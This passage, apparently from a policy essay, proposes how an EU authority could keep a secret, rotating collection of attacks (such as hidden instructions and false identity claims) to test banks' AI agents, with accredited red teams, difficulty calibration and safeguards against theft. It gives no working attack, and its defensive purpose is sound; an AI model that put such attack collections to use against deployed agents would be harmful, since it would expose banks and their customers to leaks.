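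4. The authority publishes old attacks once suppliers have had time to protect their products, so that outside experts can judge their quality.

The authority would also need to measure whether different sets of attacks are comparable in difficulty. It could keep an old banking agent unchanged and run every new set of attacks against it. If that agent leaked in 5% of attempts last year and leaks in 10% this year, the new attacks are probably harder, and a bank whose leak rate rose from 1% to 2% may not have become less secure.

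It is uncertain whether European courts would accept this. They have insisted that people be able to read the standards that bind them, and a company facing an EU fine has a right to see the evidence, within limits for confidential material. The authority could argue that the rule is public because it states which kinds of attack the agent must resist and how often it may fail, and that the attacks themselves are only evidence. Schools similarly publish the syllabus but keep the exam paper secret until the day. A court might still object if the secret attacks made the rule stricter in practice than its text.

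### How the split would work

For the bank's agent, the standard would list the categories of attack, such as hidden instructions and false claims of identity, and set the minimum testing effort, the scoring rule, the records to be kept and the report format. The regulator would set the pass mark. The authority would choose the attacks in each category, replace them every month or two, and add some that the intelligence services had seen criminals use.

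An accredited red team would then spend its ten days looking for weaknesses that no stored attack exposes, and would have to send anything new to the authority. Every test would add to the collection, and the authority wouldn't need to employ all the best attackers itself. Europe's tests of major banks already separate fixed rules from current threats in a similar way.

The split needs a competent authority, and Europe may not have one yet. In November 2026 three non-profits, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers wrote to EU leaders, calling on them to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, including their evaluation results. They complained that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also reports that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details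 of recent safety incidents, including their number. If the Commission has to ask companies how many incidents there were, it is some way from being able to keep an up-to-date collection of attacks.

A central store of working attacks would also attract thieves. If someone stole it, criminals could use the attacks against every bank in the scheme, and a dishonest developer would know the tests in advance. The authority could limit the damage by sending each attack to affected suppliers soon after it first succeeds, though the attacks would then stop being useful as tests sooner.

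National authorities' tests might also diverge. If 27 authorities each held their own attacks, the company that supplies the bank's agent could again have to go through 27 tests. One EU body could hold the collection for everyone, or authorities could accept one another's results after checking that their attacks were about equally hard for the same older agent to resist. Allied countries outside the EU could join on the same terms. Governments that don't trust each other probably wouldn't share attacks, but they could still use the same procedure and report format, so that each country's regulator could at least understand what the other's had done.
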